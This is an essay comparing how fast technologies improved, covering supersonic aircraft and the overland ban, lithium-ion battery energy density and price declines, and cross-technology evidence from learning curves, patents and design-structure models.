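Any given material sets something close to a hard limit on aircraft speed, but engineers could always go faster by using a more exotic metal, burning more fuel or accepting a shorter flight. Each gain in speed required larger tradeoffs than the last.

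### The value of the hours saved

Each doubling of an aircraft's speed costs more than the last but saves half as much time. Over the 5,550 kilometres between New York and London, going from 450 to 900 kilometres an hour saves 6.2 hours. The next doubling saves 3.1 hours, and the one after that saves 1.5.

Time on the ground reduces the benefit further. If a passenger spends four hours getting to, through and from the airports, cutting the flight from 7.5 hours to 3.5 shortens the whole journey by only 35%. Concorde's return fare between New York and London was about $12,000, according to Korn Ferry. Assuming a business-class return cost $5,000, Concorde passengers paid $7,000 more to save eight hours, or $875 an hour. Some people value their time that highly, but too few to fill large fleets.

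Most of that fare had to cover costs other than fuel, including maintenance of a tiny fleet. At 16 passenger-miles per gallon, a return trip burned about 430 gallons per passenger, which costs about $1,300 at $3 a gallon, compared with $260 to $410 on a 747. Korn Ferry reports that 14 Concordes made fewer than 100,000 flights in 27 years, an average of fewer than 265 a year each. Concorde made fewer trips than its rivals, although an airliner that crosses the Atlantic in half the time should make more and spread its fixed costs over them.

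### How much the ban mattered

The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft merge on their way down into two sharp jumps in pressure, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public reaction by having military aircraft produce 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. The tests helped turn opinion against supersonic airliners, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). Congress stopped funding Boeing's planned Mach 2.7 airliner, the 2707, in 1971. Two years later the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1 over the United States.

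Many American politicians regard this ban as the main reason that airliners never got faster. In his executive order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), President Trump blames "outdated and overly restrictive regulations" for more than 50 years without supersonic flight over land. Congressman Troy E. Nehls's office makes the same complaint about the FAA in *House Passes Nehls’ Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight* (2026).

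The best argument for this view is that the ban weakened the incentive to eliminate the boom. The ban applied to speed, so a company that eliminated the boom still could not have carried passengers over land at Mach 1.1. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the proposal to replace the ban, explains that in 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and had no good way to monitor it. The agency granted exemptions only for research and testing. The ban also closed the American interior to supersonic flight, which removed many of the routes airlines could have flown. With more routes, manufacturers would have built more Concordes and spread the fixed cost over more aircraft.

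But the ban still let airlines fly supersonic over the Atlantic, which had many wealthy passengers and almost no one below to disturb. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought Concordes. Their governments had paid to develop the aircraft and never recovered the money. British Airways did eventually make an operating profit on its Concordes, mainly by charging very high fares on its New York route. Korn Ferry puts the aircraft's operating costs more than 80% above those of rival aircraft. In Concorde's 27 years of service, no manufacturer saw enough demand on ocean routes to build a successor.

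The timing also counts against the ban as the main cause. Congress abandoned the 2707 before the ban existed. Pan Am and TWA, the most important potential buyers of Concorde, gave up their options in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued its final rule. This evidence is not conclusive, because the FAA had proposed the rule in 1970 and airlines could anticipate it. The rise in oil prices came too late to explain those cancellations. Prices quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974, which made new orders much less likely.

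Without the ban, there would probably have been more supersonic travel and more work on quieter designs. Repealing it in 1980 would have given Concorde more routes, but the plane would still have burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a 747.

### The same industry, a different measure

After 1958, aircraft manufacturers kept innovating, but they focused on cutting costs, above all the cost of fuel. Between the late 1960s and 2014, the average new jet's fuel burn per passenger-kilometre fell by about 45%. In the United States, the inflation-adjusted price of flying a mile more than halved between the late 1970s and the late 2010s. Better aircraft contributed to that fall, as did fuller planes and the deregulation of fares in 1978.

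Much of the fuel saving came from the engines. A jet engine produces thrust by accelerating air backwards, and it wastes less energy if it accelerates a lot of air gently than if it accelerates a little air violently. If the aircraft flies at speed V and the exhaust leaves at speed Vⱼ, the share of the energy that goes into moving the aircraft is

2 ÷ (1 + Vⱼ/V)

An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second has a propulsive efficiency of 59% if its exhaust leaves at 600 metres a second, and 83% if it leaves at 350. Engine makers lowered the exhaust speed by adding ever larger fans at the front. The engines on early 707s had no fans, while the fans on the 787 are nearly three metres across. Engines that wide would create far too much drag at Mach 2, so most of this progress was of little use to supersonic aircraft. As engineers improved ordinary airliners, a supersonic one would have had a larger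 efficiency gap to overcome.

Airlines have turned down faster aircraft several times. In the early 1960s Convair offered the 990, somewhat faster than the 707, and sold only 37. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98, 15 to 20% faster than existing airliners. Airlines told Boeing they would rather have lower costs, and in 2002 it dropped the project in favour of the aircraft that became the 787, which promised to use 20% less fuel at the usual speed. No law stopped ordinary airliners from flying slightly faster, so the Sonic Cruiser's cancellation is good evidence that airlines themselves preferred efficiency. Their profit margins are projected to be about 3.9% in 2026, according to figures given by Korn Ferry, so saving fuel matters far more to them than shortening a flight.

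### Why speed did not produce more speed

Faster aircraft did almost nothing to help engineers design still faster ones, so the tool loop in aircraft speed was close to zero. Designers spend their time on calculations, wind-tunnel tests, construction and flight trials, and none of these takes less time because existing aircraft fly at Mach 3 instead of Mach 1. Research flights provided useful data, but they did not increase the amount of work an engineer could do in a day. Computers did, but they came from another industry and helped the designers of slow aircraft just as much.

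The production loop was weak because manufacturers built so few fast aircraft: 3 X-15s, 32 SR-71s and 20 Concordes, including prototypes. Under Wright's law with a 20% learning rate, the twentieth aircraft takes 38% as much labour as the first, and the 1,500th takes about 10%. Production of the 747 passed 1,500.

Sales could not pay for the next advance either. Governments financed nearly all the records after 1945, because they wanted bombers and spy planes that could outrun an enemy. By the 1960s, ballistic missiles could deliver warheads far faster than any bomber, anti-aircraft missiles could reach high-flying aircraft, and satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot. Military interest in extreme speed then faded, and without government funding the records stopped.

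### Supersonic projects in late 2026

The 2025 executive order gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban. The agency proposed the repeal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months late, and the rule is not yet final. Under the proposal, civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure jump at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, or 18 times as strong. Aerospace America points out that the pressure limit does not directly measure how annoying people find the noise.

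The FAA expects operators to meet this limit through Mach cutoff, which relies on the lower atmosphere being warmer than the air at cruising height. Sound travels faster in warm air, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the shock waves turn back up before they reach the ground. Sound travels at about 295 metres a second at cruising height and 340 metres a second at ground level on a mild day. Without wind, an aircraft can therefore fly at up to Mach 1.15 (340/295) without a boom reaching the ground. Favourable winds and temperatures allow somewhat higher speeds.

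This is much slower than the aircraft that companies want to sell. At Mach 1.15 an airliner flies at about 1,225 kilometres an hour, 36% faster than at Mach 0.85, and a 4,000-kilometre flight across the United States takes about 70 minutes less. But it has to fly at speeds where wave drag is especially severe.

Flying faster over land will require a quieter boom. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft with a very long nose, is meant to keep the shock waves from merging, so that people hear a soft thump. It first flew on 28 October 2025, at only 230 miles an hour (AIN, 2026, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*). It went supersonic on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions for its noise tests (Aviation Week, 2026, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission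 Conditions’*). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53.

NASA took ownership of the X-59 from its builder, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November. Ryan (2026), in *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*, reports that NASA will next run acoustic tests over California, then fly the aircraft over several American communities and survey residents. Even if people accept the noise, the proposed rule would not allow booms above its pressure limit, however soft they sound. The FAA wants more research first, and it doesn't expect an international standard for quiet booms before 2031.

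The American company Boom Supersonic is developing a Mach 1.7 airliner called Overture. Its smaller test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025, and on 21 November 2026 the company fired the core of its new engine for the first time. The core will first go into 42-megawatt gas turbines to power AI data centres, with deliveries planned from mid-2027 (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). Boom may thus get a funding loop that Concorde lacked, though the money would come from electricity generation, where flight speed is irrelevant.

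Overture's own engine still needs a complete prototype and certification. The FAA also has to set noise limits for takeoff and landing. It doesn't expect anyone to apply for certification of a supersonic airliner under the current proposal alone. United Airlines has agreed to buy 15 Overtures if they meet its requirements, with an option on 35 more. In October, United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said Boom would miss its 2029 target, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). If Overture enters service, it will be about 15% slower than Concorde was in 1976.

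## Battery energy density: slow gains under a chemical limit while prices collapsed

A lithium-ion battery stores energy by moving lithium from one material to another. Sony began selling such batteries in 1991, and they now power nearly all phones, laptops and electric cars. Since 1991, the energy stored per kilogram in the best ones has grown three- to fivefold, depending on which batteries are counted, while the price per kilowatt-hour of storage has fallen by more than 97%. Price had much more room to fall than energy per kilogram had to rise, because chemistry limits the latter and current products already reach more than half of that limit.

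### Cells, packs and announcements

Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, compiled 1,716 records of lithium-ion cells, the sealed units that are combined with a casing, wiring and cooling to make a battery pack. They tracked the 98th percentile of each year's cells to avoid relying on one exceptional product. Energy density at that percentile rose from about 80 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) in 1991 to just over 250 in 2018, which is 4.3% a year, or a doubling every 16 years. Energy per litre rose slightly faster, from about 200 to over 700 watt-hours.

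The 2026 figures come from two sources. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) lists the energy density that the latest generation of each battery type can reach. *Cell Energy Density Roadmap to 2035* (Nigel, 2026), an engineering website's analysis of 541 cells, uses the single best cell in production. The last column shows the midpoint of Nigel's projection.

| Type of cell | IEA, Wh/kg | Nigel, Wh/kg | Projected for 2035 |
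|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel-based cathode, conventional anode | 265 | 351 | 385 |
| Next-generation cell in a size for cars | – | 381 | 500 |
| Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) | 205 | 230 | 255 |
| Sodium-ion | 175 | 175 | 210 |

Battery energy density has grown 3.5% a year since 1991 if the best cell of 2026 stores 265 Wh/kg, or 4.6% a year if it stores 381 Wh/kg. The projections imply growth of only about 1% a year for conventional nickel-based cells until 2035, and 3% for the next generation.

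Battery packs store less energy per kilogram than their cells. If cells make up 65% of a pack's weight, LFP cells at 205 Wh/kg give a pack with 133 Wh/kg. Raising the cells' share to 80% gives 164 Wh/kg, a 23% gain with no change in the cells. Manufacturers have raised this share by mounting cells directly in the pack or the car's frame, without the intermediate boxes called modules.

Companies announce high-density cells well before they bring them to market. According to Nigel, every car-sized cell that reaches 450 to 500 Wh/kg is still a pre-production sample. Electronic Design's *This New Lithium Cell Tech May Put SpaceX Out of Business* (2026) reports that Amprius planned to start producing a 500 Wh/kg cell in the last quarter of 2026, but for high-altitude drones rather than cars.

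### Why a kilogram holds so little

When a cell charges, lithium ions move from the positive electrode (the cathode) to the negative one (the anode). They return when the cell discharges, and both times electrons travel between the electrodes through the external circuit. The energy stored is the charge moved multiplied by the voltage. Each lithium ion carries one unit of charge, so 6.9 grams of lithium always carry 26.8 ampere-hours (Ah).

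Lithium itself weighs very little, but the materials that hold it are heavy. Graphite, the usual anode, takes up one lithium atom for every six carbon atoms, so it needs 72 grams of carbon for 26.8 Ah. The classic cathode, lithium cobalt oxide, weighs 98 grams for each 6.9 grams of lithium. A cell can remove only about half of this lithium before the crystal becomes unstable, which doubles the weight needed to 196 grams. Together,

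26.8 Ah ÷ (0.072 + 0.196) kg = 100 Ah/kg

At about 3.9 volts, the average voltage when almost no current flows, this gives 390 Wh/kg. The lithium that moves makes up only 2.6% of the weight.

This ceiling includes only the two active materials. A working cell also needs metal foils to carry the current, a liquid electrolyte for the ions to travel through, a separator to keep the electrodes apart, and a can. Thicker electrodes reduce the share of foil and separator in the cell, but the ions then have further to travel, so the cell charges more slowly.

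Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology* quotes the physicist Fred Schlachter comparing batteries with computer chips. Chipmakers can keep making transistors smaller because electrons take up almost no space on a chip. Ions and electrodes do take up space, and chemical reactions fix the voltage, so a large gain requires a different chemistry. His argument holds for energy density but does not cover price.

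### Filling the same can

Much of the progress so far came from fitting more active material into a cell. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, compared cells of one standard size, slightly larger than an AA battery, from the late 1990s and the early 2010s. The charge that a gram of cathode material could hold rose by 30%. The can also contained 40% more of this material by weight, partly because manufacturers made the foils and separators thinner. Finally, the share of the cathode's charge that the cell used rose from 84% to 95%. The combined gain is

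1.30 × 1.40 × 1.13 = 2.06

Usable charge thus doubled in about 15 years, while the voltage hardly changed.

Manufacturers can't repeat most of these gains. A cell that uses 95% of its cathode's charge can gain at most another 5%. The active material's share of the cathode coating rose from 90.5% to 96%, so only 4% of the coating is left to replace. Makers also cut the anode's excess capacity, a safety margin beyond what the cathode needs, from 40% to 7%. Further progress therefore depends increasingly on the materials themselves.

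### What new materials buy and what they cost

For any pair of electrodes, the ceiling is

energy per kilogram = V ÷ (1/q₁ + 1/q₂)

where V is the voltage and q₁ and q₂ are the charges that a kilogram of each electrode can hold. The table applies this to several chemistries, with rounded typical voltages and a capacity of 200 Ah/kg for the nickel-rich cathode. The weights are for discharged cells, in which the lithium sits in the cathode.

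| Cathode and anode | Charge, Ah/kg | Voltage | Ceiling, Wh/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-used cobalt oxide, graphite | 100 | 3.9 | 390 |
| LFP, graphite | 117 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Nickel-rich oxide, graphite | 130 | 3.7 | 480 |
| Nickel-rich oxide, silicon | 189 | 3.4 | 640 |
| Nickel-rich oxide, lithium metal | 200 | 3.8 | 760 |
| Sulphur, lithium metal | 1,167 | 2.15 | 2,500 |

The IEA's 265 Wh/kg is 55% of the ceiling for a nickel-rich cathode with graphite.

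Replacing most of the cobalt with nickel lets a cell remove more of the lithium at ordinary voltages, which raises the ceiling by about a quarter. But the crystal shrinks and cracks when it loses so much lithium. When overheated, it also releases oxygen at lower temperatures than cobalt oxide does, which helps fires spread.

Silicon holds nearly ten times as much charge per kilogram as graphite, yet it raises the ceiling on energy density by only a third, because the cathode accounts for almost all the weight once the anode is light, and because silicon slightly lowers the voltage. Silicon's main problem is that its particles swell to nearly four times their original volume when fully charged, while graphite expands by roughly 10%. The swelling breaks a thin protective film on each particle's surface, and regrowing the film consumes lithium and electrolyte.

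A lithium-metal anode needs no host because the lithium plates directly onto a foil. But it tends to plate unevenly and can grow needles that pierce the separator and short-circuit the cell. The Canadian company Moli Energy sold lithium-metal cells in the late 1980s and recalled them in 1989 after some caught fire. Sony's cell stored its lithium in a carbon host instead. Modern anodes therefore include a host largely for safety, even though it makes up much of their weight.

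A solid electrolyte stores no energy itself, but it could block the needles, which would make lithium metal practical, and replace a flammable liquid. However, electrodes swell and shrink as lithium moves, and a solid can't flow to fill the gaps. Many designs therefore have to press the layers together, which adds weight and cost to the pack.

Sulphur has by far the highest ceiling, because each light sulphur atom takes up two lithium atoms. It conducts electricity poorly, so the cathode needs a lot of added carbon. Compounds that form partway through the reaction also dissolve in the electrolyte and drift to the anode, where they waste sulphur and lithium. Prototypes have typically stored 300 to 500 Wh/kg, at most a fifth of the ceiling, and they also have the problems of a lithium-metal anode.

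Small losses matter because they compound. If a cell with no spare lithium keeps a fraction f of its capacity in each cycle of charging and discharging, it keeps fⁿ after n cycles. Retaining 80% after 1,000 cycles requires f = 0.99978, a loss of about one part in 4,500 per cycle. At f = 0.999, the cell falls to 80% after 223 cycles. In a car that travels 400 kilometres on a charge, the first cell would reach 80% after roughly 400,000 kilometres and the second after roughly 90,000.

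Chemists have spent three decades finding electrolytes and additives that form a stable film on graphite. Silicon and lithium metal need different electrolytes and additives, so each new chemistry starts with a higher limit on energy density but a much shorter life. Some customers can accept the shorter life. A solar-powered drone that charges by day and discharges by night uses one cycle a day, so 200 cycles last more than six months.

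The American company QuantumScape reported progress on this problem on 11 November 2026. Joule Post's *QuantumScape Osprey Solid-State Battery Reaches 1,000 Cycles at 1 Atmosphere* (2026) reports that its new lithium-metal cells kept about 80% of their capacity after 1,000 cycles under no more than atmospheric pressure. That would meet the usual standard for a car. But the cells' five-minute charge was at 80°C, and their energy density of 1,100 watt-hours per litre is a projection. The company's earlier cell measured 844 watt-hours per litre.

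Fully solid-state cells are still prototypes, according to the IEA. The Chinese manufacturer BYD plans to sell its first car with them from 2027, and Toyota plans to follow by 2028. The IEA expects only expensive vehicles to use them until the first half of the 2030s.

### The price of a kilowatt-hour

Ziegler and Trancik reconstructed prices from 25 data series and found that the inflation-adjusted price of cells per kilowatt-hour fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018. That is a 33-fold improvement, while energy per kilogram improved about threefold. From 1992 to 2016 the price fell by 13% a year. With each doubling of the cumulative number of cells sold, it fell by 20% for all cell types combined and 24% for cylindrical cells.

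Earlier studies had estimated learning rates from 14 to 30%. The choice of years explains part of this spread, since even a single price series gives very different rates for different periods. Simple extrapolations of the older data gave dates from 2009 to 2027 for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives an average cell price of $74 per kilowatt-hour for 2025, so the later dates were closer.

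The best-known current price series, from the research firm BloombergNEF, covers whole battery packs. McKerracher, who heads the firm's transport research, reports that the average price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. It rose to $117 in 2026, only the second annual increase in the series. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 on the new survey's basis, which makes the increase 5%. After inflation, the 2026 price was still 92% below its 2010 level, a fall of nearly 15% a year.

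The increase had little to do with technology. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to American tariffs, Chinese tax changes and strong demand for batteries that store electricity for power grids and data centres. Prices rose 16% in North America, to $145, and fell 4% in Europe, to $130. Pack prices rose 23% for stationary storage but only 2% for electric vehicles. BloombergNEF expects prices to start falling again, but more slowly than before.

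Some of the earlier price fall may not last either. The IEA notes that many leading cathode material makers have operated at a loss since 2023, so recent battery prices have partly depended on those losses.

### Research, scale and practice

A learning rate shows how price moves with production, but not why. To find the causes, Ziegler and colleagues broke the cost of a cell into parts, such as cathode material, foil, separator and factory costs, and calculated how much each change contributed to the total. Between the late 1990s and early 2010s, the estimated cost fell from $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour.

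| Cause | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Research and development | 54% |
| Larger factories and bulk purchasing | nearly 30% |
| Learning from routine production | 2% |
| Other, including metal prices | 14% |

More than 90% of the research contribution came from chemistry and materials science. Ziegler told MIT News that research remained the largest source of savings long after the batteries went on sale.

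The tiny share for learning depends on a narrow definition, which covers only improvements in the yields of materials and cells, on which data were scarce. Some of the savings under "other" probably came from practice too. Dividing the savings from cheaper cathode materials between research, scale and metal prices also required judgement, but research accounted for the largest share under nearly every division the researchers tried. The result doesn't cover recent years, when factories grew enormously and scale may have mattered more.

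Changes that raised energy density accounted for about 48% of the total cost reduction. A can, a separator and an hour of factory time cost about the same however much energy the cell holds, so doubling the energy halves their cost per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the reduction came from changes that did not raise density, such as cheaper materials and plants that made 120 million cells a year instead of 27 million.

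### Why production did less for density

The production loop mainly lowered prices. Ziegler and Trancik also calculated a learning rate for a measure that combines price with energy per litre, and found 26.6% for all cells, compared with 20.4% for price alone. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplied price by 0.796 and the combined measure by 0.734. Since 0.796 ÷ 0.734 = 1.08, energy per litre rose by about 8% per doubling. At these rates, ten doublings cut the price by about 90% but only slightly more than double the density.

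Making more cells lets a company buy materials in bulk, automate its lines and waste less, but it doesn't change how many lithium atoms a crystal can hold. Production affects density mostly through the funding loop, and research has raised density only slowly. The same study measured research effort by patent filings. Its figures imply that energy per litre rose by 19% with each doubling of cumulative patents, so doubling density takes 16 times as many patents. This corresponds to returns to research, r, of about 0.25, compared with 5 for chip density. Patents are a crude measure, and r would be higher if companies now file more of them for each real advance.

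With r at 0.25, density could sustain its own growth only if a 1% increase in density raised research effort by 4%. Denser batteries did open large new markets, first in portable electronics and then in cars, but there is almost no tool loop to add to this effect, because a better battery does little to help chemists find the next one faster.

Many buyers have also stopped paying for the highest density. According to the IEA, LFP cells supplied over 55% of the battery capacity in new electric vehicles in 2025, although they store less energy per kilogram than nickel-based cells. LFP packs were more than 40% cheaper per kilowatt-hour, partly because many went into stationary storage, where weight hardly matters. In a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery, LFP cells at 205 Wh/kg weigh 66 kilograms more than nickel-based cells at 265 Wh/kg. If the nickel-based pack costs $130 per kilowatt-hour and the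 LFP pack costs 40% less, the buyer saves about $3,100.

Cheap lithium-ion cells also make it harder for a denser chemistry to enter the market. Suppose a new cell has a hundredth of lithium-ion's cumulative production. At a learning rate of 20%, it would cost 4.4 times as much, even if its first unit had cost the same. Real entrants can reuse some equipment and knowledge, so the gap is usually smaller. But a new battery plant often takes more than five years to approach full output, while established cells keep getting cheaper. Ziegler and colleagues warn that markets may lock in the existing technology too early, and suggest that public policy may be needed to prevent this.

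## What the five histories have in common and where they differ

At their fastest, the five technologies improved at very different rates. The cost of sequencing halved in five months, while battery energy density took 16 years to double.

| Improvement measure | Fastest period and rate | Loops present | What slowed it | What restarted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1959–1975, doubled every year | all three, with funding the most important | each gain needs more research and costlier processing | nothing yet for density, though specialised chips still improve quickly |
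| Cost of sequencing a genome | 2007–2012, halved every 5 months | weak production loop | a one-time change of method ran its course, and one supplier dominated | new competitors since 2022, at a much slower pace |
| Cost per kilogram to orbit | 1960 to early 1970s, halved every 5 to 6 years | almost none at first, then production and funding loops through Starlink | throwaway rockets, few customers, little competition | cheaper rockets from 2010, reusable boosters, Starlink |
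| Aircraft speed record | 1903–1913, doubled every 5 years | almost none | drag, heat, the small value of the hours saved, and the end of military interest | nothing yet |
| Battery energy per kilogram | 1991–2018, doubled every 16 years | weak funding loop | the limits of the chemistry | it never stopped, but faster growth needs new materials |

### Room to improve

Chips and sequencing gained the most because their makers could shrink the parts or run more of them at once. A transistor only has to switch, and it can do that at almost any size. A sequencing machine can read billions of fragments side by side. But a battery needs a certain weight of material for each unit of energy it stores, and a rocket's exhaust can carry no more energy than its propellant releases. Reaching orbit still became much cheaper, because propellant is only a small part of the cost.

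Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, put numbers on the advantage of shrinking. If s is the width of a chip's features, the number of calculations per second in a given volume is proportional to 1/s³, because more transistors fit in and each one switches faster. Making the features 10% smaller raises performance by 37%, and halving them raises it eightfold. (Since clock speeds stalled, halving them has given something closer to a fourfold gain.) In a combustion engine, power grows with the volume of the chamber and heat loss with its surface, so the power per unit of volume is

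a − b/s

where s is now the size of the engine and a and b are constants. A bigger engine does better, but its power per unit of volume can never exceed a.

A larger sample shows the same divide. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, collected records for 28 technologies, whose performance grew by 3 to 65% a year. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the data with two technologies added. The median rate is about 35% a year for the eight technologies that store, send or process information, and 9% for the ten that store, convert or carry energy. LEDs, which turn electricity into light, are an exception at 36% a year, but the measure was light per lamp, which also rises when manufacturers build more powerful lamps.

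Slow technologies often improve exponentially too. Nagy and colleagues found this pattern in beer production and offshore gas pipelines, and concluded that information technology is unusual only in its speed. They fitted six rules, including Moore's law and Wright's law, to the early years of 62 cost histories and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind, but the errors varied about ten times as much from one technology to another as from one rule to another.

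Even a good forecasting rule leaves wide uncertainty. Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. Farmer and Lafond model such uncertainty as a trend with a random shock each year. The effects of these shocks persist, so the range widens with each additional year forecast.

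### Estimates from patents

Most technologies have no long performance records, so researchers have tried to infer their rates of improvement from patents. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that technologies whose patents attract many citations within three years tend to improve faster (a correlation of 0.76). *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021) describes how Singh, Triulzi and Magee fitted a formula relating patent data to the 30 measured rates, then used it to estimate rates for 1,757 fields. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for managing computer networks.

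Triulzi and Magee's data cover four of the five technologies in the table above, but not spaceflight.

| Technology | Measure | Years of data | Measured growth per year | Estimate from patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | transistors per processor | 1972–2006 | 36% | 44% |
| Genome sequencing | bases per dollar | 1970–2004 | 29% | 12% |
| Passenger aircraft | passengers × miles per hour | 1926–1975 | 12% | 6% |
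| Batteries | watt-hours per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 7% | 12% |

Improvement rates estimated from patents distinguish the broad groups, with a median of 41% for the information technologies and 12% for the energy ones. They are much less reliable for a single technology. Batteries and genome sequencing get about the same estimate, although sequencing actually improved four times as fast. Three of the four estimates are off by a factor of about two, and an estimate for a field with no performance records could easily be as wrong.

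### What production changed

In batteries, production lowered cost far more than it raised physical performance, but some costs fall more slowly than others as production grows. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) points out that Wright's famous 20% learning rate applied to labour, and that he found a rate of only 5% for raw materials. At those rates, ten doublings of production would reduce labour to 11% of its original cost and materials to 60%. A manufacturer that began by spending equally on both would then spend 85% of the total on materials, so more practice at assembly would save little.

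Some technologies do not get cheaper. *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* quotes research by Doyne Farmer's group, which found that solar power cost 0.1% as much per watt as it had 70 years earlier, while nuclear power had become more expensive.

Larger samples only weakly support the contrast between cost and performance. Nagy and colleagues tracked only unit cost, so their data can't test it. In Triulzi and Magee's data, three energy technologies measured per dollar (solar cells, wind turbines and fuel cells) improved at a median rate of 9.5% a year. Five measured per kilogram (batteries, capacitors, flywheels, combustion engines and electric motors) improved at a median rate of 7%. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is small and based on only eight technologies.

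### Plateaus that ended

Launch costs plateaued mainly because demand and competition were weak and rockets were used only once, not because of physical limits, and the plateau eventually ended. Long plateaus that later end are common in other technologies too. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical technology trends, finds that the land speed record did not rise for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970. The record for the tallest structure did not rise for 46 years after 1963, nor did the highest temperature at which a material superconducts for 27 years after 1988. These records depend on a few expensive attempts, so they probably stall more often than the prices of mass-produced goods. Still, a plateau of several decades is weak evidence that a technology has reached a permanent limit.

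A shortage of new basic ideas, such as ways to exploit a natural effect, can also cause a plateau, as Basnet and Magee show in a simulation. Inventors combine existing ideas in pairs, but no combination can use the same basic idea twice. Five basic ideas allow 31 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. When inventors have tried them all, progress stops until science supplies another basic idea, which roughly doubles the possibilities. With plenty of basic ideas, the pool of ideas grew by about 12% per step. When inventors began with five and science added new ones slowly, growth came in bursts and averaged 4%. The history of sequencing fits this pattern, since its steep fall in cost followed a change of method.

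### Dependence on outside effort

None of the five technologies had a tool loop strong enough to sustain progress without growing outside effort. Chips came closest, but chipmakers still had to expand their research. Aircraft speed is the closest we have to an experiment in removing outside effort, because the records stopped soon after governments withdrew their money, and there has been no equivalent test for chips.

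Nagy and colleagues mention evidence that may point the other way. Over long periods, information technologies have improved faster than exponentially, which a strong tool loop would produce. But research effort that grew at an increasing rate would produce the same curve. The 62 cost histories and 30 performance histories don't record how much a technology helps its own designers, so they can't show which explanation is right.

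### How connected parts slow a design

In McNerney and colleagues' model of trial and error, connections between parts can also slow a design's improvement. Take a fan made of a switch, a motor and a set of blades. Engineers can change the switch by itself, but they have to change the motor and blades together. As before, they draw random new costs between 0 and 1, but now they keep a change only if it lowers the combined cost of all the affected parts.

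If the switch costs 0.1, one trial in ten finds a lower cost. The motor and blades are harder to improve because both new costs have to be low in the same trial. If the pair costs 0.2, one trial in 50 succeeds, and if it costs 0.1, one in 200 does. Halving the cost makes success half as likely for the switch and a quarter as likely for the pair.

As a result, each doubling of the total number of trials cuts the cost of the switch by 50% and the cost of the pair by 29%. Suppose the switch and the pair each account for half of the fan's cost. After a hundredfold increase in trials, the switch costs a hundredth as much as before and the pair a tenth. The pair now makes up 91% of the total, and the fan improves at the pair's pace.

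More generally, a part is hard to improve if even the simplest change that affects it involves many other parts. Let d be the number of parts in that change. The parts with the highest d determine how fast the whole design improves in the long run, and each doubling of trials multiplies the total cost by 2^(−1/d), using that highest d. The total number of parts doesn't matter, so a chip with billions of transistors can improve quickly if engineers can change one kind of part without disturbing the rest.

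If many parts share the highest d, their ups and downs average out and the total cost falls steadily. If only one part has it, progress is irregular because the cost barely moves until a rare trial succeeds.

This may help explain the divide between information and energy technologies. Basnet and Magee cite Daniel Whitney's argument that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips are. A power source has to match the device it drives, and parts often have to do several jobs to keep the machine small. Side effects such as waste heat and corroding electrodes also take up design effort. In a rocket, each part's weight affects every other part.

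McNerney and colleagues suggest testing the model by calculating d from engineers' charts of which parts affect which. But progress also depends on how hard each part is to improve by itself, which is difficult to measure separately. The model also assumes that engineers search at random within a fixed design, but real engineers often escape a bottleneck by changing the design, as sequencing engineers did when they abandoned capillaries.

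### Technical structure or research effort

Basnet and Magee suggest that technical structure may explain most of the difference between fast and slow technologies, and research spending much less. In their model, all technologies draw on a common pool of ideas that grows at a rate K. Each technology improves at the rate

A × K ÷ d

where d is the number of parts that a typical change affects and A is the exponent that links performance to size. A is about 3 for calculations per unit of chip volume and about 1 or less for engines. Their main evidence against the importance of effort is Benson and Magee's finding that technologies with more patents do not improve faster.

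This finding conflicts less with the research equation than it may seem to, because steady growth in that equation depends on how fast research expands rather than on how much of it a field does. A ÷ d in Basnet and Magee's formula plays the same role as r, so technical structure could help explain why r is about 5 for chip density but only about 0.25 for battery density.

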